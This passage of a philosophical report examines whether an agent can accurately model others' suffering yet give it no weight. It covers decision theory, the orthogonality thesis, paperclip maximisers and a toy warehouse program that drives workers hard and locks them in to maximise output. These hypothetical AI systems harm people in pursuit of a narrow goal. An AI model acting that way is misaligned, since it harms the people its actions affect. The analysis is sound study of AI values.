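# Can an agent model others' suffering accurately and still ignore it when it acts?

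## What it means to represent suffering and to ignore it

In 1751 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked whether anyone out walking would "tread as willingly on another's gouty toes" as on the hard pavement. He was sure that nobody would. Suppose a walker who knows what gout is sees a bandaged foot on the shortest line to where he is going. He can tell that stepping on it will hurt badly, and that its owner will shout and jerk it away. He treads on it anyway, shifting his balance in advance because he expects the foot to move. All his predictions are correct. He bears the man no grudge and takes no pleasure in the shout. He uses what he knows about the pain only to work out where to put his weight.

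Moral philosophers have long asked whether an agent can model others' suffering accurately and still, without incoherence, give that suffering no weight in itself when it chooses. They have also asked what would be wrong with such an agent, and artificial intelligence researchers have taken up both questions again. An agent here is anything that chooses among actions based on the results it expects, whether it is a person, an animal or a machine. Any agent that lives among beings who can suffer has a practical reason to model their suffering, because pain changes what people and animals do. Hume was writing about anyone "who wears a human heart", which excludes many conceivable agents.

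### The parts of an agent

Decision theorists commonly take an agent apart into a world model, a utility function and a decision rule. The world model predicts what will happen, including what would follow from each action open to the agent. The utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. The decision rule is the procedure that turns predictions and utilities into an action. The usual one is to pick the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

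EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over the possible outcomes *o*.

The probabilities P come from the world model and the numbers U from the utility function.

Machine learning has nearly the same division under other names. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) defines a world model broadly, as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. A separate reward function scores progress on a task, and a policy selects the actions. Zhu adds that a world model needs to capture only what is useful for its purpose. A street-sweeping robot, for example, might get by with a model that includes kerbs and litter but not human illness.

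A more capable agent probably could not. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. By "competent" they mean that on every goal made of up to *n* sub-goals, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. Their proof works by interrogation. Offer the agent a choice between two incompatible sub-goals, and its choice reveals which one it is better placed to achieve. Ask enough such questions and the answers pin down the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

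√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an event follows an action half the time, an agent that performs perfectly on goals with up to 51 sub-goals yields an estimate of that probability within 0.1 of the true value. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one still yields an estimate within about 0.14. If people's reactions to being hurt are part of the environment, the agent must contain information about those reactions.

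Under the theorem, an agent may still be ignorant of rare events, and one that looks only one step ahead need not have learned a model at all. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent observes the whole state of its environment, but nobody observes another's pain directly. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment, and to less general agents than the original proof required.

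Neither result derives the agent's goals from its world model. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with two older lines of work. Planning computes a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model. All three methods need two of these components to recover the third, so we can't tell what the walker wants just from knowing that his forecasts are excellent.

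### Causal relevance, instrumental weight, final weight

An agent can "treat suffering as significant" in several senses. The example of a dentist about to drill helps distinguish them. Her world model gives the patient's pain *causal relevance*, meaning that changing the pain changes the model's predictions, in this case about whether the patient's jaw will jerk. Suppose that without pain relief, there is a 30% chance of a jerk that does £200 of damage at the dentist's expense. A £10 injection stops both the pain and the jerk, while a £4 head clamp stops only the jerk.

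| Option | Price | Expected damage | Total cost, counting money only | Total cost, counting severe pain as a further £50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill without relief | £0 | £60 | £60 | £110 |
| Injection | £10 | £0 | £10 | £10 |
| Clamp | £4 | £0 | £4 | £54 |

A dentist who cares only about money and a dentist who also cares about her patients' pain may both give a numbing injection, and their patients could not tell them apart. For the first dentist, the pain has *instrumental weight*, which means it influences her choice only because it affects something else she wants. If a clamp removed the financial reason to inject, she would use the clamp instead. The second dentist would continue to inject because the pain also has *final weight* for her, which means it influences her choice for its own sake, even when all its effects on other things are held fixed. This comparison assumes that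 the patient cannot complain or go elsewhere, since his pain could then cost the dentist money even with the clamp. In this report, an *indifferent agent* is like the first dentist in that its world model represents others' suffering as causally relevant, but its utility function gives that suffering no final weight.

A pain can also have only causal relevance. The dentist may predict that a sore jaw will keep the patient awake tonight, even though nothing she wants depends on how he sleeps. Conversely, a dentist who cares about a pain may give it final weight even when it changes nothing else, as in a patient who can neither move nor remember. Hume had much the same test in mind when he specified that the walker has no quarrel with the gouty man, and claimed that even a very selfish person will prefer the good of others "if every thing else be equal".

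*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives formal versions of some of these ideas. It represents a decision problem as a diagram in which causal arrows connect the agent's decision, its utility and other variables. A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to changes in it. A variable has an *instrumental control incentive* if the agent's influence on it affects the agent's utility, which requires a path of arrows from the decision through the variable to the utility. In the paper's example, a system recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. An emotional user may be easier to predict, so the system may get more clicks by showing posts that stir strong emotions.

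The user's feelings matter a great deal to that system's choices, but only because they affect clicks. The diagram would contain the same kind of path if a designer had written the user's distress directly into the utility function, so a control incentive doesn't show that the system gives distress any weight for its own sake. Testing for that requires holding clicks fixed while varying distress. Everitt and colleagues also note that every optimal policy may affect a variable in a particular way even though the agent has no control incentive on it, because the effect is a by-product. Much of the harm that an indifferent agent does would be of this kind.

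The distinction between final and instrumental value comes from moral philosophy. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, separates it from the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, offers a reason to do so, because the way people value a thing can differ from the way it has value. Langton's machiavel, for example, treats a person as a mere means although she has value in herself. Final weight is likewise a fact about the agent. An agent may give suffering no final weight even if suffering is bad in itself, and the lack of weight is no evidence that it isn't bad.

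Langton also noticed that a man may value his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, which is neither for the ring's own sake nor for anything the ring brings about. Suffering can matter in this way too. Suppose a dentist gives numbing injections only because she swore an oath to spare her patients pain. Causing pain would itself break the oath, rather than lead to a breach of it. To find out whether her patients' pain has final weight for her, we must ask what she would do if she had never sworn the oath.

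Malice differs from indifference. Hume imagined a creature "absolutely malicious and spiteful" and called it worse than indifferent. In the table, a dentist like that would enter the £50 as a gain. On Philosophy Talk's *The Psychology of Cruelty*, the psychologist Paul Bloom argued that people do some of the worst things to each other because they appreciate the victim's humanity. Such a torturer gives suffering a lot of final weight, but counts it in favour of an act.

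### Understanding suffering and being moved by it

"Understanding" suffering can mean two things. A dentist has *predictive understanding* of toothache if she can predict and explain how a person with toothache behaves and what would change that person's state. She has *phenomenal understanding* if she knows what toothache feels like to the person who has it. A dentist with perfect teeth might have a very high degree of predictive understanding and seemingly lack the phenomenal kind. Being moved to do something about the toothache seems distinct from both, though some philosophers deny that anyone can know how the pain feels without being moved in this way.

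Psychologists discuss the same subject using the word "empathy", which Edward Titchener introduced into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Cognitive empathy* is recognising what another person feels. *Affective empathy* is being moved to a matching or concerned feeling. In *Against Empathy*, Bloom makes nearly the same distinction, between understanding that someone is in pain and suffering because they suffer, and he calls the second "emotional" empathy. Cognitive empathy does not require phenomenal understanding, since people who have never had a migraine can learn to recognise one in a colleague.

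Affective empathy also does not guarantee that an agent gives another's suffering final weight. *The Nature of Empathy* separates personal distress, which is about oneself, from concern, which is about the other person. Someone who finds a child's crying unbearable may comfort the child or put in earplugs. If either would satisfy the listener equally well, the child's misery has only instrumental weight, because it matters to the listener only as a cause of their own discomfort.

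Søvsø and Burckhardt, in *Into Your (S)Kin*, argue for a conception of empathy that combines epistemic, affective and motivational elements. By that standard the money-minded dentist does not empathise with anyone. She still predicts her patients' pain just as accurately, so this definition cannot settle whether an agent like her is possible.

### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known general claim that leaves room for indifferent agents is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go together with "more or less any final goal". The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles. One of his examples, now standard, is the *paperclip maximiser*, an imagined agent whose only final goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible.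 It gives no final weight to anything else, including suffering, but it would still have good reason to study what hurts people if they kept it from getting steel.

Bostrom writes "more or less" because he concedes some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" restricts the thesis to logical possibility, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not follow that anyone could easily give a superintelligent agent whatever goal they liked. *Orthogonality*, a page from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book on the dangers of AI, makes the same reservation, that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. A reader could therefore accept the thesis and still expect every AI that people actually build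 to care about pain. Bostrom also wrote that simple goals like paperclips would be easier to build in than humanlike values, but that is a separate claim about engineering, and he made it years before there were large language models trained on human writing.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, so his thesis is narrower than it may sound. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, because such a man could still be a superb planner. He also argues that even if there were moral facts that motivate everyone who fully grasps them, an agent might plan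 brilliantly and lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

If the thesis is true as he states it, an agent can be excellent at predicting suffering and still be indifferent to it, but the thesis doesn't show that this is possible for an agent that also knows what the pain feels like. *If Anyone Builds It* describes an AI devoted to making tiny titanium cubes that could pass a written ethics exam and remain unmoved by the answers. This example has the same limit, because the exam would test whether the AI can work out what is right, not whether it knows what a burn feels like.

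### What is in dispute

People who object to the indifferent agent make four different claims about it, and a good reply to one often doesn't answer another.

The boldest claim is that indifference is **inconsistent**, meaning that any agent that models suffering accurately but gives it no final weight must contradict itself somewhere. A single coherent example would refute this, however contrived. A related worry comes from moral internalism, the view that whoever sincerely judges an act wrong is necessarily at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. Internalism alone excludes the walker only if he sincerely judges that he ought not to tread on the foot yet feels no motivation at all to step aside.

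A second group of critics accept that the agent contains no contradiction but say that it is **missing knowledge**. On this view, the walker correctly predicts the shout but doesn't know how gout feels, and if he knew, he would care. The philosopher David Pearce argued this against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in an online exchange in 2013. Correct predictions can't refute this view, because the critics already accept that the agent makes them.

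Another charge is that indifference is **irrational or immoral, though consistent**. Parfit made this kind of charge against the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Pearce's remark, archived on HedWeb, that a burger-eater who discounts a cow's much stronger preference is "still irrational" is at least partly a charge of the same kind. One can accept half of the charge without the other, for example by thinking the walker wicked but finding no fault in his reasoning. Neither verdict is a basis for predicting how an agent will act, since an agent that deserves both may go on treading on feet efficiently.

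The last claim is that indifference is **unstable or unlikely**. An agent might start out indifferent but stop being so as it learns or alters itself, or the processes that produce agents (evolution, upbringing, the training of AI systems) might rarely produce an indifferent one. Both possibilities are compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Hume's confidence about the gouty toes is a claim of this kind, since he based it on what "daily experience and observation" had taught him about human beings. How far it extends to other agents depends on how they acquired their goals.

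## How an agent can model suffering and give it no weight

Inconsistency is the easiest of the four charges to test, since a single example of a consistent agent that models suffering and gives it no weight would refute it. An agent that maximises expected utility scores each action by multiplying the probability P of each possible outcome by its utility U and adding up the results. Suffering can affect P, by making some outcomes likelier, or U, by making an outcome better or worse in the agent's ranking. The formula doesn't require whatever affects P to affect U as well. A gambler may study how much each jockey weighs because weight slows a horse down, even though he only wants to win his bets.

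### A manager that values only output

Suppose a computer program sets the pace of work in a warehouse, and its utility is simply the day's output. It has a good model of the workers. It measures their suffering in points, and it knows that each point adds five percentage points to the chance that they walk out. At a hard pace their suffering is 8, so the chance of a walkout is 40%. Output is 120 if they stay and 40 if they leave. At a gentle pace their suffering is 2, the chance of a walkout is 10%, and output is 90 if they stay and again 40 if they leave. The expected outputs are:

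- Hard pace: 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × 40 = 88
- Gentle pace: 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85

The program picks the hard pace.

If the workers become a little less patient, so that each point of suffering adds six percentage points, the hard pace is worth 81.6 and the gentle pace 84, and the program switches to the gentle one. (The two paces are worth the same when each point adds 1/18, or about 5.6 percentage points.) Someone who saw only the switch, with suffering falling from 8 to 2, might think the program cares about the workers, but its utility function hasn't changed and still doesn't include suffering.

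If the figure is five percentage points again and the program can lock the doors, it does so, because this stops anyone from walking out and guarantees an output of 110. Suffering rises to 9, and the program predicts this increase correctly. Locking the doors is useful to it only because suffering makes people leave.

A designer could make the program give weight to suffering by subtracting a penalty *w* for each point of it. The hard pace would then score 88 − 8*w*, the gentle pace 85 − 2*w*, and the locked doors 110 − 9*w*. The gentle pace beats the hard one once *w* exceeds 0.5, but it beats the locked doors only once *w* exceeds 25/7, or about 3.6. A small final weight can therefore still allow very bad treatment. With *w* = 1, the program would choose the gentle pace while the doors had to stay open, but would lock the workers in as soon as it could.

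### Telling ignorance from indifference

A program might also drive the workers hard because its model leaves out the effects of their suffering. A program that expects a walkout on a quarter of all days, whatever the pace, would expect 100 from the hard pace and 77.5 from the gentle one. It would choose the hard pace, as the indifferent program does, but for a different reason. The table shows what four programs would do in three situations.

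| Program | 5 points per point of suffering | 6 points per point of suffering | 5 points, doors can be locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant of the link between suffering and walkouts | Hard | Hard | Locked |
| Indifferent (*w* = 0) | Hard | Gentle | Locked |
| Cares slightly (*w* = 0.4) | Hard | Gentle | Locked |
| Cares more (*w* = 4) | Gentle | Gentle | Gentle |

We can test for ignorance by changing how much suffering reduces output, telling the program about the change, and seeing whether its choice changes. If the effect grows enough, the indifferent program switches to the gentle pace, while the ignorant one stays at the hard pace. A rise from 4 to 5 percentage points would be too small, because even a well-informed program would stay at the hard pace. The program with *w* = 4 doesn't switch either, but only because it already uses the gentle pace. If we tell it that suffering no longer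 causes any walkouts, it switches to the hard pace, which then scores 88 against 82 for the gentle pace.

The program also needs to be given information about the change, rather than discovering it by trial and error. A program that only kept a running average of output at each pace would switch to the gentle pace after enough days of low output, without representing suffering at all. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) include a similar condition in their definition of an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if it knew that the consequences of its actions had changed.

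Once a program has shown that it knows what suffering does, the next step is to offer it a way to cut the link, such as the locked doors. A program that gives suffering enough final weight will refuse. One that gives it only a little will accept because the extra output counts for more, and so will one that gives it none. A tester can tell those last two apart by removing the hard pace, leaving only the gentle pace and the locked doors, and making the locked doors less profitable. If they yielded 86 rather than 110, any program with *w* above 1/7 would choose the gentle pace. If they yielded exactly 85, any program that gave suffering even the slightest final weight would choose the gentle pace, and only a program that gave it none would have no preference.

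A program has to know about suffering before it can take it into account. It might give suffering a lot of final weight and still choose the hard pace because nobody has told it that the hard pace hurts. Until it found out, it would behave like the ignorant program in the table, and anyone who judged its values from its first few choices would get them wrong.

Tests of this kind can't always show whether a program gives weight to suffering. A program with *w* = 0 might wrongly predict that each point of suffering will also reduce output by four units some weeks later, through sabotage that no lock can prevent. It would then score every option exactly as the program with *w* = 4 does and make the same choices in all three situations. The first program would treat the workers gently only because it predicts sabotage, while the second would do so because it gives weight to their suffering. Side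 bets could distinguish the two, because only the first would bet that sabotage is coming.

Savage's theorem, a 1954 result in decision theory, generalises this trick. If an agent consistently ranks every conceivable action, including every possible bet, then its choices determine both its probabilities and its utilities. Richens and colleagues point out that most current AI systems don't meet the theorem's strong assumptions about rationality. They also note that one can fit beliefs and utilities even to a policy that picks actions at random, which has learned nothing about the world.

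It is even harder to infer what an agent wants if the agent isn't fully rational. A program that wanted its workers to be comfortable, but always picked the option it ranked last, would act just like one that wanted them to suffer and planned perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough to tell such programs apart. The warehouse test therefore works only if we can assume that the program picks what it ranks highest and believes what we tell it. Otherwise, we need other evidence about how the program makes its choices.

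### What consistency demands

None of this shows yet that the indifferent program is free of contradiction. The standard account of consistent preference comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who set it out in the 1940s. They considered preferences between gambles, where a gamble is any list of outcomes with their probabilities, and the usual modern statement of their theory has four axioms:

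- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or ranks them equally.
- Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when both come with the same C the rest of the time.

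An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

The indifferent program satisfies these axioms. Its preferences are complete and transitive because it ranks gambles by expected output, and numbers can always be put in order. The locked doors (110), the hard pace (88) and the gentle pace (85) illustrate continuity. A gamble with a 12% chance of locked doors and an 88% chance of the gentle pace has an expected output of 88, so the program ranks it equal to the hard pace. Independence holds because mixing A and B with the same C shrinks the difference between them without reversing it. If A beats B by 10 units, then a 30% chance of A beats a 30% chance of B by 3 when the other 70% is C in both gambles.

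The program satisfies completeness, which requires it to compare any two outcomes but allows it to rank them equally. It ranks a day of 110 units and terrible pain equal to a day of 110 units and no pain. A program that subtracts four units for every point of suffering also satisfies the axioms, as does a cruel one that adds four.

A program can have inconsistent preferences if it counts suffering in some comparisons but not in others. For example, a program might choose the option with more output when suffering differs by six points or less, and the option with less suffering when the difference is larger. It prefers the hard pace to the gentle one, since they differ by six points and the hard pace yields more. It prefers locked doors to the hard pace, since they differ by one point and locked doors yield more. But it prefers the gentle pace to locked doors, because they differ by seven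 points. Someone could lead it around this cycle, take one unit of output for each switch, and leave it where it started with three fewer units. The indifferent program can't be exploited this way, and neither can one that gives suffering a fixed weight.

A program would also be incoherent if it forecast a 40% chance of a walkout and then chose as though there were none, because it would be failing to use its own model. The indifferent program uses its model's forecasts when it chooses.

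A critic can fairly reply that satisfying the axioms is a low bar. At any given moment, Parfit's man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays can satisfy all four too. The axioms only constrain how one agent's preferences fit together, so they don't include Pearce's demand that a stronger preference count for more even when it belongs to someone else. Pearce may be right that reason demands more, but he needs a further premise about why another's preferences should count in my choices, and the indifferent agent can reject that premise without contradicting itself. The axioms therefore give no grounds for calling the agent inconsistent, unless some kind of understanding or judgement that the warehouse program lacks would create a contradiction.

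### From calculation to action

The warehouse program is a toy with three options, but Yudkowsky argued in his exchange with Pearce that a much more intelligent agent, one that understood people in depth, could be indifferent in the same way. His example is a paperclip maximiser. It learns from its observations which actions lead to which states of the world, and it always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. It decides whether to modify itself by the same criterion. He argued that a superintelligence should be able to calculate how many paperclips each action would produce, and that if this calculation is possible, so is a machine that acts on the result. In his view, the agent needs no pleasure or pain of its own, and no belief that paperclips are good.

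Armstrong gives a longer version of the argument in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He thinks the orthogonality thesis is trivially true for agents with an explicit utility function, since the programmer could have written a different function and left the planning machinery unchanged. He then sets this case aside because neural networks, evolved programs and humans don't have a separate utility function to swap.

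For those cases Armstrong relies partly on an imagined Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. An AI with only human-level ability and some goal G could ask the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, then take the one that best serves G. Together, the two would be a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must also deny that anyone could build an Oracle. Armstrong finds that very hard to believe, because every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions, and one would have to claim that this general skill works only in the service of certain goals.

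Armstrong also points out that people work skilfully towards goals they don't share when someone pays or threatens them. Some have organised the logistics of genocide for a salary. The payment or threat changes what they work towards without making them less clever. He suggests that a single machine could combine both roles, with a simple part that checks progress towards G and rewards or punishes a cleverer part.

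Someone who thinks that understanding suffering means caring about it could reply in two ways. The first is that anything able to answer hard questions about people accurately would come to care about them, so the Oracle would start to slant its answers. This is implausible for questions about walkout rates, which a table of past frequencies could answer. It is less clearly wrong for questions that can be answered only by knowing what pain feels like, if there are any. The second is that no single thing in Armstrong's combined system both understands suffering and ignores it, because the Oracle understands it and its partner ignores it. That is true, but the expected-utility formula has the same division between P, which represents the suffering, and U, which gives it no weight. A critic who rejects the combined system for this reason is asking for more than a world model that represents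 suffering accurately.

We can infer little about how likely indifferent agents are from the argument that they can exist. Armstrong, like Bostrom, claims only that such agents can exist, and he doesn't try to show that goals and intelligence vary freely as agents develop. He says his arguments make this claim more probable for agents that humans could actually build, but don't "prove" it. For those agents, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's final goals very little. He expects that particular teams using particular methods will build the first advanced AIs, and that they will probably aim for a small range of the possible goals. For those teams, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone won't give a machine good goals.

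### When an indifferent agent needs to track suffering

An indifferent agent has a reason to model suffering only when the suffering affects something else the agent wants. The causal influence diagrams of Everitt and colleagues show when it does. In a diagram of the warehouse, arrows run from the pace of work to suffering, from suffering to walkouts, and from walkouts to output. Another arrow runs directly from the pace of work to output, because people who work faster ship more.

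Some suffering exists before the program chooses a pace. Suppose that on half of all mornings the workers arrive sore, with 4 points of suffering on top of whatever the pace causes. On those mornings the hard pace yields an expected 72 and the gentle pace 75. On the other mornings they yield 88 and 85, as before. A program that can't tell the mornings apart averages 80 with either pace, while one that can will choose the gentle pace on sore mornings and the hard pace on the others, and average 81.5. Knowing about the soreness is therefore worth 1.5 units of output a day, and the program should give up almost that much to find out.

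Everitt and colleagues call this value of information, which a variable has if observing it before choosing would raise the best expected utility the agent can achieve. They also prove a rule for telling from the diagram whether a variable can have value of information. The variable must be able to provide information about utility beyond what the agent's other observations provide. If soreness leads to walkouts only by worsening the workers' mood, and the program already has an exact reading of their mood, then it gains nothing by asking whether anyone is sore.

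An agent may also respond to suffering without observing it. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades from the high school they went to. Race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school affects the grades. Every optimal predictor therefore has a response incentive on race, although race isn't among its inputs. If the university withholds the name of the school from the program, the incentive disappears. Similarly, a warehouse program that sees only how slowly people climb the stairs in the morning may adjust the pace of work to their pain.

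Neither concept applies to the suffering that the chosen pace will cause, because the program can't observe it before choosing. The relevant concept is the instrumental control incentive. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, the program has this incentive if its utility would change when suffering followed from one choice and everything else from another. If the program could combine the output of the hard pace with the suffering of the gentle one, the chance of a walkout would be 10%, and expected output would be 112 rather than 88. The program therefore has an incentive to control suffering, and would choose to give the workers a cheap painkiller if it could. Once the doors are locked, expected output is 110 whatever the workers feel, so the incentive is gone and the 9 points of suffering are a side effect. The incentive would also be gone if a designer had written an objective that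 excluded the path through suffering.

### Must a capable agent have such a model?

So far this shows when modelling suffering would help an agent. Several theorems support a stronger claim, that sufficiently capable agents must have learned a model of whatever matters to their success. Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns an agent that keeps the same goal while its environment changes. An outsider alters something in the environment, for example by fixing a variable at a certain value, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent then has to choose well without retraining. They proved that if the agent chooses optimally after every such change, and after every random mixture of such changes, its choices reveal the whole causal structure of the variables that affect its utility, including any that it can't observe. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its choices reveal an approximation,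 and for small shortfalls the error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

Their proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. The warehouse gives the idea. Suppose an outsider doesn't know how much each point of suffering adds to the chance of a walkout. Call it *r*. The outsider makes the workers sore by *b* extra points, tells the program, and raises *b* until the program switches from the hard pace to the gentle one. A little algebra shows that the two paces are level when

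*r* = 1 / (18 + *b*).

If the switch comes at *b* = 2, then *r* must be 1/20, the 5% we started with. The outsider has learned how suffering affects the workers just by watching what the program does, so the program must have contained that information.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the warehouse, because it assumes that the agent's decisions don't influence utility by changing the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended, since they made this assumption mostly to simplify the proofs. The current theorem would cover a clerk who earns a bonus for forecasting walkouts accurately. If the company starts to hand out painkillers, the clerk must know how the drug affects pain and how pain affects walkouts to keep forecasting well. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment. The doctor must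 judge their risks without a period of trial and error.

The theorem also has a small exception for finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable affects the spread of utility but not its average. More importantly, the theorem covers only the causes of utility. If sore workers sleep badly but their sleep never affects output, even a perfectly adaptable program may not model their poor sleep.

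The later theorem by Richens and colleagues instead covers an agent that pursues many goals in an environment that stays the same. It applies to an agent that ultimately wants only output if that agent is also good at a wide range of sub-goals. Achieving many goals requires less knowledge than adapting to changes in the environment. An agent that can adapt has to learn which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, for instance whether pain lowers the workers' mood or a low mood makes their pain worse, but an agent that achieves many goals may not need to learn this. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem shows only that an agent's policy encodes a model, not whether the agent uses the model to plan.

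The assumptions seem to matter less in practice than in theory, at least in simple settings. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. They could still extract a model from each agent's choices, and the models' average error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of sub-goals.

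*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that an agent do well on average. The argument reduces prediction to betting. Suppose an agent must bet on one of two incompatible results, and the better bet wins 75% of the time. If the agent's success rate is at least 95% of the best possible rate, it can't be making the worse bet more than 7.5% of the time. So an agent that does well at bets about whether more than ten workers will leave must be distinguishing situations in which they will from those in which they won't. Nayebi's results also cover agents that choose partly at random. The theorem in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* covers such an agent too, provided that it succeeds more than half as often as the best possible one.

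Nayebi also deals with hidden states, and pain is one. Suppose two workers look the same this morning, but one of them hurt his back yesterday and is much more likely to leave. An agent that does well at bets about such workers must remember something that distinguishes them. The theorem doesn't require it to remember the pain, since remembering that one of them is likely to quit would be enough. Nayebi also shows that even perfect performance on the simplest version of these tests doesn't guarantee knowledge of what would have happened otherwise. The agent may know exactly what proportion of workers leave at each pace without being able to tell whether a particular man who left at the hard pace would have stayed at the gentle one. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

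### Models that leave suffering out

Some AI systems exploit this freedom. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a standard calculation called a Bellman update judges a state by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of the states likely to follow. Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent if they give the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions. They argue that a system with limited capacity should learn a model that gets these updates right, rather than one that predicts everything it could observe. Such a model can be simpler without making the system perform worse. They think this helps to explain the success of several systems, including MuZero, DeepMind's program that learned to play chess and Go without being told the rules.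 *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) similarly notes that traditional methods risk modelling aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

For the warehouse, a sufficient model could consist of three numbers: 88 for the hard pace, 85 for the gentle pace and 110 for locked doors. A program with this model wouldn't represent workers at all, but it would make the same choices as the indifferent program, including locking the doors, so the workers would be no better off. Suffering causes every walkout, but the three numbers already include its average effect, so the program doesn't need to represent it separately. By this report's definition, the program isn't an indifferent agent, because suffering has no causal relevance in its world model.

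Value equivalence doesn't contradict the theorems, because it is relative to a set of policies and value functions. The more of these a model has to get right, the fewer models qualify. Three numbers are enough for a program that makes one choice a day in a warehouse that never changes. If the program also has to plan for next week, it has to predict how many workers will be left by then. If it has to respond at once to news about painkillers or a change in the workers' patience, it needs a model of the effects of suffering. The program with three numbers would keep to the hard pace on the day the rate rose to six percentage points, and would continue until it had lost enough output to learn a new number.

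## Whether knowing how suffering feels must move the knower

The warehouse program can forecast walkouts without knowing what a sore back feels like. Pearce thinks indifference is possible only because of this kind of ignorance. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) calls a mind without this ignorance a "full-spectrum" superintelligence, because it would understand every conscious being's point of view as well as it understood physics. The next year he defended his view against Yudkowsky and others in comments on the LessWrong forum post *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013), an introduction to the theory of rational choice.

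### Pearce's argument

Pearce didn't number his premises, but his argument comes to this:

1. A fully intelligent agent understands every fundamental feature of the world, and how experiences feel is one of them.
2. To grasp agony as its subject does is to grasp that it matters urgently.
3. Giving extra weight to one's own point of view is an error of perspective, which a fully intelligent agent wouldn't make.
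4. So a fully intelligent agent wouldn't disregard anyone's agony.

For the first premise, Pearce argues that facts about experience are as objective as the mass of the electron, so an agent that can't grasp them has incomplete scientific knowledge. For the second, he points out that someone whose hand is in a fire doesn't ask whether an "ought" follows from an "is", because the sense that they ought not to be in this state is part of the pain. He doubts that "I'm in agony; but the agony doesn't matter" even makes sense. For the third, he says that evolution made each of us feel like the centre of the universe because the illusion helped our ancestors reproduce.

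In the comments, Pearce applied this to Jane, a character in the FAQ who has a fairly weak desire for a burger, while the cow has a very strong preference not to have its throat cut. He claimed that with perfect knowledge of the first-person facts, Jane "could not disregard" what the cow wants. He thought that disregarding it showed a failure of cognitive competence as well as altruism.

Pearce's model of someone without this failing is the mirror-touch synaesthete, who feels sensations that they see happening to someone else. When you cut yourself, he said, such a person may feel a stab of pain as sharp as yours. He argued that you can't wantonly hurt people if you feel their pain as your own. He also found it hard to see how two agents who knew everything about each other's experiences could still disagree, and compared such a disagreement to a fist fight between two mirror-touch synaesthetes.

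Yudkowsky replied that Jane can model the cow accurately, without any false belief that she is special, and still choose the plan that gets her the most burgers. Knowing that the cow's pain is as great as her own doesn't determine what she does. Pearce asked another critic about someone who steals from his own pension fund. We would call that person irrational, although he doesn't now feel the hunger his future self will suffer. If reason requires us to give weight to that hunger, why not to the cow's pain? This is a good question for anyone who thinks that reason demands only prudence. But an agent could reject both the demand to weigh his own future suffering and the demand to weigh others', as Parfit's man does when he ignores pain he will feel on future Tuesdays.

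To refute indifference, however, Pearce needs only the claim that anyone who grasps someone else's agony gives it some weight. He doesn't need impartiality, since Jane would no longer be indifferent even if she counted the cow's pain at a thousandth of her own. The example of the burning hand doesn't establish this claim, because the burned man grasps that *he* must get out of the fire. Pearce says only that the point "perhaps" extends to other people's suffering.

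### Modelling a mind without sharing its design

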